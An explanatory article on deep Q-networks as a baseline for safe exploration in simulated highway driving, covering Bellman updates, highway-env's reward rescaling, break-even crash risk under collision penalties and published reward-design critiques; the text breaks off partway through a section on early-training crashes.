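# Deep Q-networks as a baseline for safe exploration in simulated driving

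## What is a deep Q-network, and what would it mean for one to explore safely?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns by trial and error which of a few actions is worth most in each situation. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights, to estimate the worth of each action from a description of the situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, observes what follows, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Researchers at DeepMind built the first DQN in 2013 to play video games. Researchers in automated driving later used DQNs for decisions about lanes and speed, mostly in simulators, and the DQN became their usual baseline, the standard method against which they measure new ones. Because a DQN crashes often while it learns, they tend to compare it with methods designed to learn with fewer crashes.

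DQN is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the *agent*) learns from a numerical score for its actions rather than from correct answers.

### One decision on a highway

For example, an agent might control a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 25 metres behind another car travelling at 20 metres per second. The driving literature calls the agent's car the *ego vehicle*. The *state* is the description of the traffic that the agent receives at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The *actions* are the things the agent can do next: keep its speed, slow down or change lane. After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The task's designer writes the rule for the reward, typically so that driving fast increases it and crashing reduces it by a *collision penalty*.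 An *episode* runs from the starting position to a crash or a time limit.

The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over the rest of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The discounted total, or *return*, from time *t* is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of γ. Suppose that driving fast earns a reward of 0.9 per second and driving slowly earns 0.7. The ego vehicle could keep driving fast for five seconds, then hit the car in front and earn nothing more, or it could slow down now and earn the lower reward indefinitely. With γ = 0.8, the plan that ends in a crash is worth about 3.0 and the slow plan 3.5. With γ = 0.5, the values are about 1.7 and 1.4, and the vehicle would prefer the plan that ends in a crash because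 the rewards it would lose after the crash are heavily discounted.

A *Q-value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and chooses as well as possible from then on. Because those later choices count, in the example with γ = 0.8, holding speed for one more second and then slowing down is worth 0.9 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.7, more than the 3.5 for slowing down at once. Holding speed has the higher Q-value until the room to brake runs out. An agent with perfect Q-values would therefore brake at the last safe second, and one whose estimates are slightly off may brake a second too late.

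### The Bellman equation and one training step

The 3.7 above came from adding the reward for one second to the discounted value of the best choice available afterwards. The Bellman optimality equation states this rule in general:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward that follows, *s′* the next state and *a′* any action available to the agent there. The star marks the true, optimal values, and 𝔼 is an average over whatever the other cars might do. The equation defines Q-values in terms of other Q-values, so an agent can learn them by starting with any guesses and repeatedly moving each one towards the value the right-hand side gives. The guesses converge on the true values if the table of states and actions is finite, the agent visits every entry often enough, and the adjustments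 shrink at a suitable rate. This method, called Q-learning, dates from 1989.

A table of Q-values is impractical for traffic because hardly any arrangement of cars occurs twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network that generalizes from situations in its training to estimate Q-values for new ones. They trained it to play seven Atari games from raw screen images. The same group's 2015 article in *Nature* extended the work to 49 games, with performance comparable to a professional games tester's, and added the separate target network that is now standard in the method. One training step in the current form works as follows.

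1. **Act.** The agent feeds the state through the network, reads off one Q-value per action, and picks an action. The simulator carries it out.
2. **Store.** The agent saves the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a note of whether the episode ended. This record goes into the *replay buffer*, a store of fixed size in which new records overwrite the oldest.
3. **Sample.** It draws a small batch of records from the buffer at random, commonly 32.
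4. **Compute the target.** For each record it works out the value that the Bellman equation implies, using a second copy of the network, the *target network*.
5. **Update the network.** It shifts the weights slightly, so that the estimate for each recorded action moves towards its target.
6. **Refresh the target network.** Every so many steps it copies the current weights into the target network, which otherwise stays as it was.

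In symbols, with θ for the weights of the network and θ⁻ for those of the target network, the target *y* and the error that training reduces are

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

If the episode ended in a crash, there is no next decision, so the target is *y* = *r*. The agent learns about crashes only through this case. Suppose the network values a lane change at 3.5, but the car in that lane is too close and the agent crashes. The target is near zero, so the update lowers the network's estimate of the lane change's value in that situation and in others that it represents similarly. Later updates then lower the value of the action that led to that situation, then the one before it, and so on.

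A deep Q-network is *model-free*, which means it learns the values of actions from recorded outcomes, without predicting where other cars will go or whether two paths will cross. It is also *off-policy*, which means its training target assumes the agent takes the best next action, even if the agent actually took a different one. The network can therefore train on records of random actions, or of actions another driver chose, just as it can on records of its own choices.

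The replay buffer and the target network both help keep learning stable. Successive seconds of driving look much alike, and a network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting to the latest stretch of road at the expense of what it had learned before. Mnih and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which the current weights determine what data arrive next, and those data push the weights further in the same direction. Drawing records at random from a large buffer breaks up the sequence and lets the agent use each record many times. Mnih and colleagues note that uniform sampling has the drawback of giving every record the same weight. In driving, this means the agent replays a crash no more often than an uneventful second behind a lorry. Without the target network, each update to the weights would also move the targets that the network is trained to match. The maximum in the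 target also tends to make the network overestimate the value of actions, a problem that a variant called Double DQN reduces.

In step 1, the agent chooses its action by *epsilon-greedy exploration*. With probability ε (epsilon) it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value. It needs some rule like this because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it might never discover that another was better. Training starts with ε at or near 1, when the Q-value estimates are still worthless, and lowers it as they improve. For the Atari games, Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first tenth of training and held it there. Stable Baselines3, a widely used open-source library, has similar defaults in its *DQN* module, which lowers ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first tenth of training. A random pick can also be the action with the highest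 Q-value, so with five actions and ε at 0.05, the agent departs from its own best estimate in 4% of its decisions.

A *plain DQN* has these parts and no safety mechanism beyond the collision penalty. Papers often call it "vanilla DQN", as does the Stable Baselines3 documentation.

### How simulators pose driving to a DQN

The standard test bed for this kind of work is highway-env, a free and deliberately simple simulator that shows traffic from above as rectangles on a road. In its default highway task, the agent's car shares four lanes with 50 other cars, which follow a fixed model of human driving. The reward increases with speed and in the right-hand lanes, and a collision reduces it. The agent makes one decision a second and its car starts at 25 metres per second, so at first it travels about 25 metres between decisions. An episode lasts at most 40 seconds and ends early if the agent's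 car crashes.

In the code, a crash *terminates* the episode, while the 40-second time limit only *truncates* it. No reward can follow a crash, so the training target omits its second term, the estimated value of the next state. At the time limit, the car could have kept driving, so a careful implementation keeps that term. An implementation that confuses the two would teach the network that no reward can follow 40 seconds of safe driving, just as none can follow a collision.

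The agent's input is a small table of numbers rather than an image. According to highway-env's *Observations* page, the table has five rows by default, one for the ego vehicle and four for nearby cars. Each row has five entries: a flag for whether the row describes a real car, two coordinates and two components of velocity. The other cars' figures are relative to the ego vehicle and scaled to a common range, so a car 8 metres ahead, 4 metres to the side and 1.5 metres per second slower appears as 0.08, 0.04 and −0.075. The simulator supplies these values exactly, without the errors a camera could introduce. However, the default setting omits traffic behind the ego vehicle, so the input doesn't include a car approaching fast from well back in the next lane, even when the agent is considering a move into that lane.

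The agent has five actions: speed up, slow down, keep the current speed, change to the left lane, and change to the right lane. According to highway-env's *Actions* page, each action only sets a target lane or speed, and built-in controllers do the steering and accelerating. If an action is impossible, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, the car carries on as before. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn to steer within a lane, and even its random actions produce orderly manoeuvres, though they may be badly timed.

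The list of actions has to be short because the network has one output per action. This lets it value every action in a single pass, and choosing an action and computing the target both require finding the largest output. Steering is continuous, so a designer has to divide it into discrete settings for a DQN, an option highway-env provides. Three settings each for steering and throttle make nine combinations, but 21 each, for smoother control, make 441, and the agent has to try them all often enough to value them. Stable Baselines3's DQN accepts only discrete actions. Highway-env's other tasks use discrete actions for crossing an intersection or reaching an exit, and continuous ones for parking and following a racetrack. For parking, highway-env's *Agent Examples* page shows a different algorithm, DDPG, which outputs a continuous action directly. DQN suits high-level decisions such as when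 to overtake, and leaves the steering itself to another controller.

The worked example in highway-env's *Getting Started* guide trains the plain DQN of Stable Baselines3 with two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 74,000 weights for a 25-number input and five outputs. The discount factor is 0.8, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about a tenth of an immediate one. The buffer holds 15,000 records, each update draws 32, and the target network refreshes every 50 steps instead of the library's default of 10,000. Training runs for 20,000 decisions, about five and a half hours of simulated driving, and took about 25 minutes on a laptop. With one update per decision, the agent uses each record about 30 times on average. The example keeps the library's default exploration schedule, so ε reaches its floor of 0.05 after 2,000 decisions, a little over half an hour of simulated driving. According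 to the guide, extensions such as Double DQN give better results than this plain version.

That example uses a faster variant of the default task, with three lanes, 20 other cars and a 30-second limit. Two studies can therefore both report a DQN "on highway-env" but use different traffic and episode lengths. An agent that crashes at a constant rate per second will complete a larger share of 30-second episodes without crashing than of 40-second ones.

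Four other simulators recur in this literature. SUMO, from the German Aerospace Center, models the traffic of whole road networks vehicle by vehicle. CARLA simulates towns and roads in three dimensions, along with cameras and other sensors. MetaDrive, according to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page, has continuous steering and acceleration and reports a *cost* for crashes and departures from the road, separate from the reward. Huawei's SMARTS focuses on traffic in which several learning agents interact.

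A DQN's task can stay simple even in a richer simulator. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained DQNs in CARLA with the same five actions as highway-env. Their basic two-lane input is a list of 29 numbers: position, velocity and heading for the ego vehicle and four neighbours, plus four facts about lanes and desired speed. The neighbours include the cars behind in both lanes. The numbers came directly from the simulator, and the car's only sensor detected collisions, so that the penalty could be applied and the episode ended.

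### What safe exploration means

Exploration is the part of learning in which the agent takes actions whose value it does not yet know. *Safe exploration* means limiting the harm done during that process. In simulated driving, the obvious measure is the number of *training collisions*, the crashes that happen while the agent is still learning. *Test collisions*, the crashes of the trained agent with exploration switched off, measure safety after learning. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might crash thousands of times in training and still learn to drive very well, or it might rarely crash in training because a rule overrode its worst choices, then crash frequently once the rule is removed.

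*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". By this definition, a method that aims for safety only in deployment can count, even if it prevents no collisions during training.

Their survey divides the methods into two families. The first changes what the agent optimises. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, which can be high even if the agent occasionally causes a disaster. A method in this family might instead maximise the worst-case return, subtract a penalty for risk (such as the variance of the return or the probability of reaching a bad state), or maximise return subject to a limit on some other quantity. For a driving agent, that quantity could be the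 expected cost per episode.

The other family leaves the objective alone and changes how the agent explores. Rules like epsilon-greedy don't account for how dangerous an action is. A designer can add outside knowledge by starting the agent with sensible values, having it learn from recorded demonstrations, or giving it a teacher, either a person or a simple controller, that steps in with advice. Another way to add such knowledge is an *action check*, a rule or model that tests each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Alternatively, the agent can use a measure of risk to make dangerous actions less likely during exploration.

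García and Fernández acknowledge that the border between the two families is not sharp, since an agent with a different objective will also try different actions. A plain DQN belongs to neither family, because its collision penalty is one more term in an ordinary reward and its exploration is random.

The division is useful because the two families fail at different times. An agent with a new objective still has to learn what the objective implies, and García and Fernández criticize constrained methods in particular for not preventing fatal outcomes in the short term. Yan and colleagues sort more recent work into soft and hard constraints. They note that soft constraints, which enter as penalties or as limits on an average, can still allow violations, especially early in training. Hard constraints are meant to rule out unsafe actions by construction, from the first step.

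This rests on a more basic claim in the 2015 survey, that an agent in a high-risk setting cannot avoid every bad outcome without some outside knowledge. An agent that explores at random has to reach a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad. The argument seems right for a DQN, except that the network generalises, so it need not hit a car in every lane and at every speed to learn that hitting cars is bad. But it starts from random weights and has no model of motion, and until it has crashed at least a few times, nothing in its data distinguishes a closing gap from an open road. Without outside knowledge, a DQN can learn to crash less often, but it will do so from the start only by luck.

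### Why count crashes that cost nothing?

A simulated crash hurts nobody, and the next episode starts at once. If a developer plans to train a network entirely in simulation and fix its weights before putting it in a car, collisions during training matter little in themselves, and only those during testing are relevant to safety.

The main reason to count crashes in simulated training anyway is that the simulator stands in for places where learning does damage. García and Fernández argue that reducing catastrophes during learning matters most when a real robot learns on the job instead of in simulation, because a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover by itself and try again. Yan and colleagues likewise see trial-and-error exploration as fundamentally at odds with putting automated vehicles on the road. A car that kept learning in real traffic would face the problem directly, and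 nobody can responsibly compare learning methods by letting them all crash on public roads. A crash rate measured among simulated rectangles that follow a fixed driving model is weak evidence of the rate on a real motorway, but it is better evidence of which of two methods crashes less, provided both face the same traffic.

There is also a practical reason to avoid crashes inside the simulator: when a crash ends the episode, the agent gathers less experience from it. An agent that crashes in the fifth second of a 40-second episode loses 35 decisions. If the researcher has fixed the number of episodes, the agent ends up with less data. If the researcher has fixed the number of decisions, as in the highway-env example, the amount of data stays the same, but the buffer fills with the opening seconds of episodes and the agent sees little of what traffic looks like later on.

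By default, MetaDrive ends an episode at a crash, but its version for safe reinforcement learning lets the car drive on after hitting a vehicle or an object, because the developers found that ending episodes too often makes training too hard. This choice also affects how to interpret crash counts. An episode in highway-env contains at most one crash by the ego vehicle, so the collision rate is the share of episodes that end in a crash, whereas an episode in MetaDrive's safe version can contain several crashes.

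## How much risk does a collision penalty tell the agent to accept?

Under a collision penalty, an agent that maximises its expected return will risk a crash whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss from crashing, so even a DQN with perfect Q-values may crash. How much risk it takes depends on the size of the penalty, the reward for speed, the discount factor, and whether a crash ends the episode. For highway-env, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

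### The default reward in highway-env

The Farama Foundation maintains highway-env. According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, most of the simulator's tasks use a reward of the form

$$R = \alpha\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - \beta \cdot \text{collision}$$

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *collision* is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and α and β are weights. In the default highway task, the Farama Foundation's source code sets α to 0.4 and β to 1, so the speed term rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 0.4 at 30. The code also adds a lane term, which rises from 0 in the left-hand lane to 0.1 in the right-hand lane. It then adds 1 to the total and divides the result by 1.5, so the worst possible total, −1, becomes 0 and the best, 0.5, becomes 1.

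| In the right-hand lane | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, no crash | 0.1 | 0.733 |
| 30 m/s, no crash | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 m/s, crash | −0.5 | 0.333 |

After rescaling, the agent receives a positive reward even for the second in which the car crashes. The crash reduces the agent's total reward mainly because the episode ends and the agent receives nothing more.

### The crash risk at which speed stops being worthwhile

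Suppose a car in the right-hand lane never crashes at 20 m/s but crashes with probability *p* each second at 30 m/s. The sums below use the simulator's one-second steps and ignore the 40-second limit.

Driving slowly forever is worth *V* = 0.733 / (1 − γ). Driving fast for one second gains 0.267 over driving slowly. With probability *p*, however, the agent gets 0.333 instead of 1, and also loses everything it would have earned afterwards, which is worth γ*V*. The two speeds are worth the same when the gain equals the expected loss:

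$$0.267 = p\,(0.667 + \gamma V) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.267}{0.667 + \gamma V}$$

With γ = 0.9, *V* is 7.33 and the break-even risk is 0.267 / 7.27, or about 3.7% a second. At that rate, about 22% of 40-second drives end without a crash. With γ = 0.99, *V* is 73.3 and the break-even risk is about 0.36% a second, which raises the share of crash-free drives to about 86%. If the risk at 30 m/s were just below 3.7% a second, a perfect learner with γ = 0.9 would still choose that speed over one at which it never crashed, and it would crash in more than three-quarters of its drives.

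The penalty itself accounts for little of what the agent loses in a crash. With γ = 0.9, a crash reduces the agent's return by 7.27, of which 0.67 comes from the drop in reward from 1 to 0.333 and 6.6 from lost future reward. With γ = 0.99, the penalty's share is under 1%. The discount factor therefore affects how much risk the agent accepts, although designers may choose it for other reasons. The DQN example in highway-env's documentation uses γ = 0.8, which gives a break-even crash risk of about 7.4% per second. At that rate, about one in ten of the example's 30-second drives would end without a crash.

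These figures measure how much risk the reward makes worthwhile, but an agent may take less. A real agent isn't limited to two speeds with fixed risks, so it would drive fast on an open road and brake behind a lorry if that earned more. But where speed and safety conflict, the figures give the rate at which the default reward trades one for the other.

### Adding a constant changes the answer

On its page, the Farama Foundation justifies the rescaling by stating that scaling or shifting the rewards does not change the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions). That is true of scaling, and of shifting if episodes never end. Here a crash ends the episode, so shifting the rewards can change the optimal policy.

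The unscaled rewards in the table give a different result. With γ = 0.9, driving slowly forever is worth 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. Driving fast gains 0.4 a second, while a crash subtracts 1 and forfeits future reward worth 0.9. The break-even risk is 0.4 / 1.9, or about 21% a second, nearly six times as high as before. The difference comes from the added 1, which rewards the car for every second it stays in the episode. Dividing by 1.5 doesn't change the break-even risk, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same factor.

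| Rewards | γ | Break-even risk per second | 40-second drives without a crash | Average distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 0.8 | 7.4% | 5% | 0.4 km |
| Rescaled | 0.9 | 3.7% | 22% | 0.8 km |
| Rescaled | 0.99 | 0.36% | 86% | 8.2 km |
| Unscaled | 0.9 | 21% | under 0.01% | 0.14 km |
| Unscaled | 0.99 | 3.7% | 22% | 0.8 km |

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the same constant added to all rewards can change the optimal policy when episodes have terminal states. Their subject is *reward shaping*, the practice of adding terms to a reward to guide learning. One form of it, *potential-based* shaping, provably leaves the optimal policy alone. The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

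$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Any potential the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving, so over a whole episode the additions cancel out. For this to work, terminal states must have a potential of zero.

A constant bonus *c* per step fits this form everywhere except at the crash, where the formula requires a bonus of *c* / (1 − γ), the discounted value of all the bonuses the agent will miss. In highway-env, *c* is 0.667 after scaling, so with γ = 0.9 the formula would add 6.67 to the crash reward instead of 0.667. With that correction, the break-even risk returns to 21%, so the shift in highway-env makes the task safer only because it omits the correction.

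The collision penalty alone doesn't determine how much risk is worthwhile. Rescaling is an option in highway-env's configuration, and if only one of two studies with the same penalty and discount factor turns it off, the risk they make worthwhile can differ almost sixfold. Rescaling also changes the effect of a larger penalty. With γ = 0.9, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the break-even risk from 21% to 3.7% without rescaling. With rescaling, the break-even risk falls from 3.7% to 0.4%, because the simulator also adds a larger constant to keep the worst total at 0.

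Shifting the rewards also affects learning. Sun and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that in value-based methods, which include DQN, a shift acts like a different starting guess for the Q-values. A new network's estimates are near zero. If all rewards are positive, the actions the agent has tried soon look better than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps choosing them. Negative rewards make untried actions look better, which encourages exploration.

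### Why highway-env forbids negative rewards

A negative shift can make crashing the agent's best choice, which is a worse problem than extra exploration. If the agent loses reward every second, a crash stops the losses by ending the episode. Suppose a car stuck behind an obstacle loses 0.2 per second. With γ = 0.9 per second, waiting forever is worth −2. If the crash penalty is 1, crashing immediately is worth −1, so the agent does better by crashing.

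The Farama Foundation's page forbids negative rewards because an agent that can find no satisfactory way forward might cause a collision early to avoid a negative return. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in rewards that penalise a car for lack of progress. When a stationary obstacle blocks the road, the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the collision penalty, so the agent may drive into the obstacle. If every reward is between 0 and 1, continuing the episode is never worth less than ending it, so the agent has no incentive to crash on purpose. It can still have an incentive to take risks for speed.

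### What published reward functions would accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021, revised 2022) that research on more realistic driving mostly did not set collision penalties more carefully than highway-env does. They reviewed every paper on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in driving, for a total of 19. For ten of these they worked out the reward function in detail, largely by writing to the papers' authors. The calculations that follow cover nine of the ten, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the other.

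Knox and colleagues' first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions. A 2019 reward function by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka for driving round a roundabout shows how this happens. The car earned about 5 points every tenth of a second at the ideal speed and lost 10 points for a collision, so it could make up for a crash in about a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that the drive that ended in a crash scored about 600 and the parked car −50. The function also has the problem with negative rewards, since the car lost five times as many points for standing still for 50 seconds as for a collision.

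The second test measures how much risk a reward function tolerates, using the *indifference point*. It adds a third drive, which reaches the destination safely, and looks for the success rate *q* at which gambling on the trip is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Each *G* is the total undiscounted reward for a drive. If a crash scores −10, parking −5 and success 10, then *q* is 0.25, and a car that crashed on three trips out of four would earn the same average reward as one that stayed parked. The researchers then convert *q* into kilometres driven per crash. The break-even calculations for highway-env are similar, but use slow driving instead of parking.

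Only two reward functions passed the first test, and both did badly on the second. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, deducted 10 for a collision and gave 1 for getting across. Its indifference point was a success rate of 83%, or about one crash in six attempts. The other came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its penalty was 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), with *v* the speed at impact in metres per second, and it was the most risk-averse of the nine. Even so, its indifference point was one crash in 26 drives of 40 metres each, or one per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a score of −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its formula gives about −2,342, and the published result follows from the second figure.)

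For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would still be acceptable.

The factor of 2,000 should be treated with some caution. The rates for people are estimates of police-reported collisions over ordinary driving, whereas LeTS-Drive's car travels 40 metres through a crowd at walking pace or slightly faster, where each metre holds more hazards and the crashes are slower. The result also depends on how long the parked car keeps losing points. The researchers assumed 120 seconds, though LeTS-Drive does not count running out of time as an ending. Adjustments of this kind do not affect the seven functions that rate a guaranteed crash above parking. The latest of the papers dates from 2020,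 so the figures describe that period rather than current practice.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, and a reader needs all four to work out a break-even risk like the one for highway-env. All eight groups that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues point out that such tuning tends to favour whichever algorithm the designers used during it.

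### Can a designer just raise the penalty?

One argument for a low collision penalty is that it keeps the agent driving long enough to learn. Early in training, an agent drives badly, so under a severe penalty it may correctly learn that staying still yields a higher return than driving. It then stops moving, gathers no experience of traffic, and never improves.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject lenient penalties as the remedy. They argue that whether a penalty stalls the agent depends on how well it currently drives, and that the definition of the task shouldn't depend on the learner's skill. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

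High penalties also make learning noisier. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) considered a task such as overtaking, in which every drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1. If accidents have probability *p*, the penalty must be much larger than 1/*p* to change the average score meaningfully. For an accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average by just 1. Nearly all the agent's scores are then around 1, and a rare −1,000 throws its estimates off. The variance of the score grows with *p* times the square of the penalty, a product of about 1,000 here. Their proof concerns algorithms that adjust the policy directly, but a DQN has to average the same skewed scores. If it learned from random batches of 32 attempts, about one batch in 30 would contain an accident. Shalev-Shwartz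 and colleagues concluded that safety should come from fixed constraints outside the learned part of the system.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the stalled car in a comparison of 12 reward designs in the CARLA simulator. One baseline, TIRL-SAC, gave −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. It used soft actor-critic (SAC) rather than a DQN, so steering and throttle were continuous, but the reward logic is the same. A parked car gets the highest possible return, 0, and speed earns nothing, so the break-even risk is zero.

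On test routes, the TIRL-SAC agent averaged 0.45 km/h, covered 1.5 metres per episode and never reached a destination. It had 0.07 collisions per episode, fewer than the 0.20 of the researchers' own method, which completed 57% of its routes. Four other methods also averaged under 0.5 km/h. Together with TIRL-SAC, they had the five lowest collision counts, so a ranking by collisions alone would have put the five slowest-moving agents first.

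The training figures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report that the TIRL-SAC agent barely moved in training either, covering 14 metres per episode with collisions in about 8% of episodes. But they give its average speed as 15 km/h, and at that speed 14 metres take less than four seconds. Episodes in their set-up also ended if the car strayed more than three metres from the centre of its lane. The distance may therefore be short partly because some episodes ended early, which this reward did not penalise.

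In another experiment, the same researchers removed the collision penalty and retrained three of the methods. One method's collision rate in training stayed at about 0.81, another's rose from 0.19 to 0.23, and the third's fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The rates with and without the penalty aren't strictly comparable, because in the runs without it, crashes into pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles no longer ended the episode or counted towards the rate. Crashes into other vehicles still ended the episode, so the agent lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Judging by the highway-env calculations, this is probably why removing the penalty made so little consistent difference.

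A penalty can also be too high without stopping the car completely. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), an agent learned to recover from a skid while avoiding an obstacle, and succeeded 82% of the time. Raising the weight on safety by 50% lowered the success rate, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. Halving the weight on progress also lowered it.

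### Penalties for near misses

A collision penalty gives the agent no information until the car hits something. An overtaking manoeuvre that clears another car by half a metre earns as much as one that clears it by ten. Abouelazm and colleagues describe several rewards that apply before a collision. Some penalise short distances to other vehicles. Others use *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their current speeds. A car 25 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of five seconds. The designer sets a threshold and applies a penalty below it, which often grows as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues favour this measure over distance, because a short gap between cars at equal speed may not be urgent, and recommend combining it with a collision penalty.

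Not everyone agrees that a reward should include such terms. The Farama Foundation's page deliberately leaves them out, on the grounds that a good learner should discover for itself that keeping its distance protects it if the car in front brakes. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping a distance as shaping, which 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used, and warn that rules of thumb can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

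Potential-based shaping would avoid that danger. If closeness to another car lowers the potential, the agent loses reward as it approaches and regains it as it moves away. The agent also regains the reward when it crashes, because a terminal state must have a potential of zero. Such a term can help the agent learn sooner which situations are dangerous, but it doesn't change the break-even risk set by the collision penalty. To make the best policy more cautious, a designer has to use a term that can change which policy is best, such as a penalty for every second spent too close to another car.

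Some evidence suggests that simple penalties for closeness make an agent keep more distance from obstacles, while larger collision penalties don't. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an agent learned to steer past pillars in a task where contact incurred a penalty of 0.2 per step and did not end the episode. Adding a penalty for closeness to the pillars produced wider clearances. Raising the contact penalty 25-fold and 50-fold, with ten training runs each, did not reproduce the effect. The researchers note that they tried only those two values. The task involved no traffic, and the algorithm was not DQN.

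In *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles*, Ran, Liang and Liu (2025) trained a DQN in SUMO to drive at 90 to 120 km/h on a busy five-lane motorway, with the usual five actions and a replay buffer that favours informative records. Their first reward covered only speed and comfort. Their second added −10 for a collision, −5 for a lane change that left less than one second's travel to the car ahead, and +2 for one that left more. Over 600 training episodes, there were 168 collisions with the first reward and 43 with the second, and the share of lane changes that broke the one-second rule fell from about 60% to 10%.

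Ran and colleagues credit the safety terms as a whole, but their experiment can't separate the effects of each term. The first reward had no collision penalty, so some or most of the improvement may come from the −10 collision penalty. A third run, with the collision penalty but without the distance term that penalizes near misses, would have shown how much the distance term adds.

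## Why does a DQN crash so often early in training?

The break-even risks for highway-env apply to an agent with perfect Q-values. A new DQN's Q-values don't yet distinguish risky actions from safe ones, so its early crashes result from inaccurate estimates rather than a preference for risk.

If a DQN crashes because it hasn't yet learned to drive, more training should reduce its crashes even if the reward stays the same. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) reports such a reduction for a plain DQN in highway-env, whose success rate in test drives rose from 63% after 20,000 decisions to 89% after 50,000. After the longer training, it also drove more slowly and changed lanes half as often. These figures come from a single random seed. A racing study, *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026), supports the same explanation. Agents that built on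 a simple controller that could already drive crashed fewer than 1,500 times in training, while agents that learned from scratch crashed substantially more often.

### Random actions

Epsilon-greedy exploration causes crashes no matter how much the network has learned. Suppose that one decision in five comes at a hazardous moment, when two of the five actions cause a crash. A random action then causes a crash with probability 1/5 × 2/5 = 0.08. The agent acts at random with probability ε, so the chance of a crash from exploration is 0.08ε per decision. Even if the *greedy* action (the one with the highest Q-value) is always safe, the probability of finishing a 40-decision drive without a crash is (1 − 0.08ε)⁴⁰.

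| ε | Crash chance per decision | Average decisions per crash | 40-decision drives without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 62.5 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 250 | 85% |

At these invented rates, random actions in highway-env's example would cause about 84 crashes in the first 2,000 decisions, while ε falls, and 72 in the remaining 18,000. Some researchers explore for much longer. In *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues had their DQN act entirely at random for 50,000 decisions before lowering ε. At 8% per decision, that would mean about 4,000 crashes before the first greedy action.

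The calculation understates the danger because it uses the same rate of hazardous moments for every driver. An agent that changes lanes at random probably gets into them more often than a careful one, and a bad lane change may make a crash unavoidable a second or two before it happens.

### Untrained Q-values

Lowering ε helps only if the greedy action is safer than a random one, and at first there is no reason why it should be. If the greedy action causes a crash in a share *g* of hazardous moments, the crash chance per decision becomes

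$$0.2\,\left[\,0.4\,\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,g\,\right]$$

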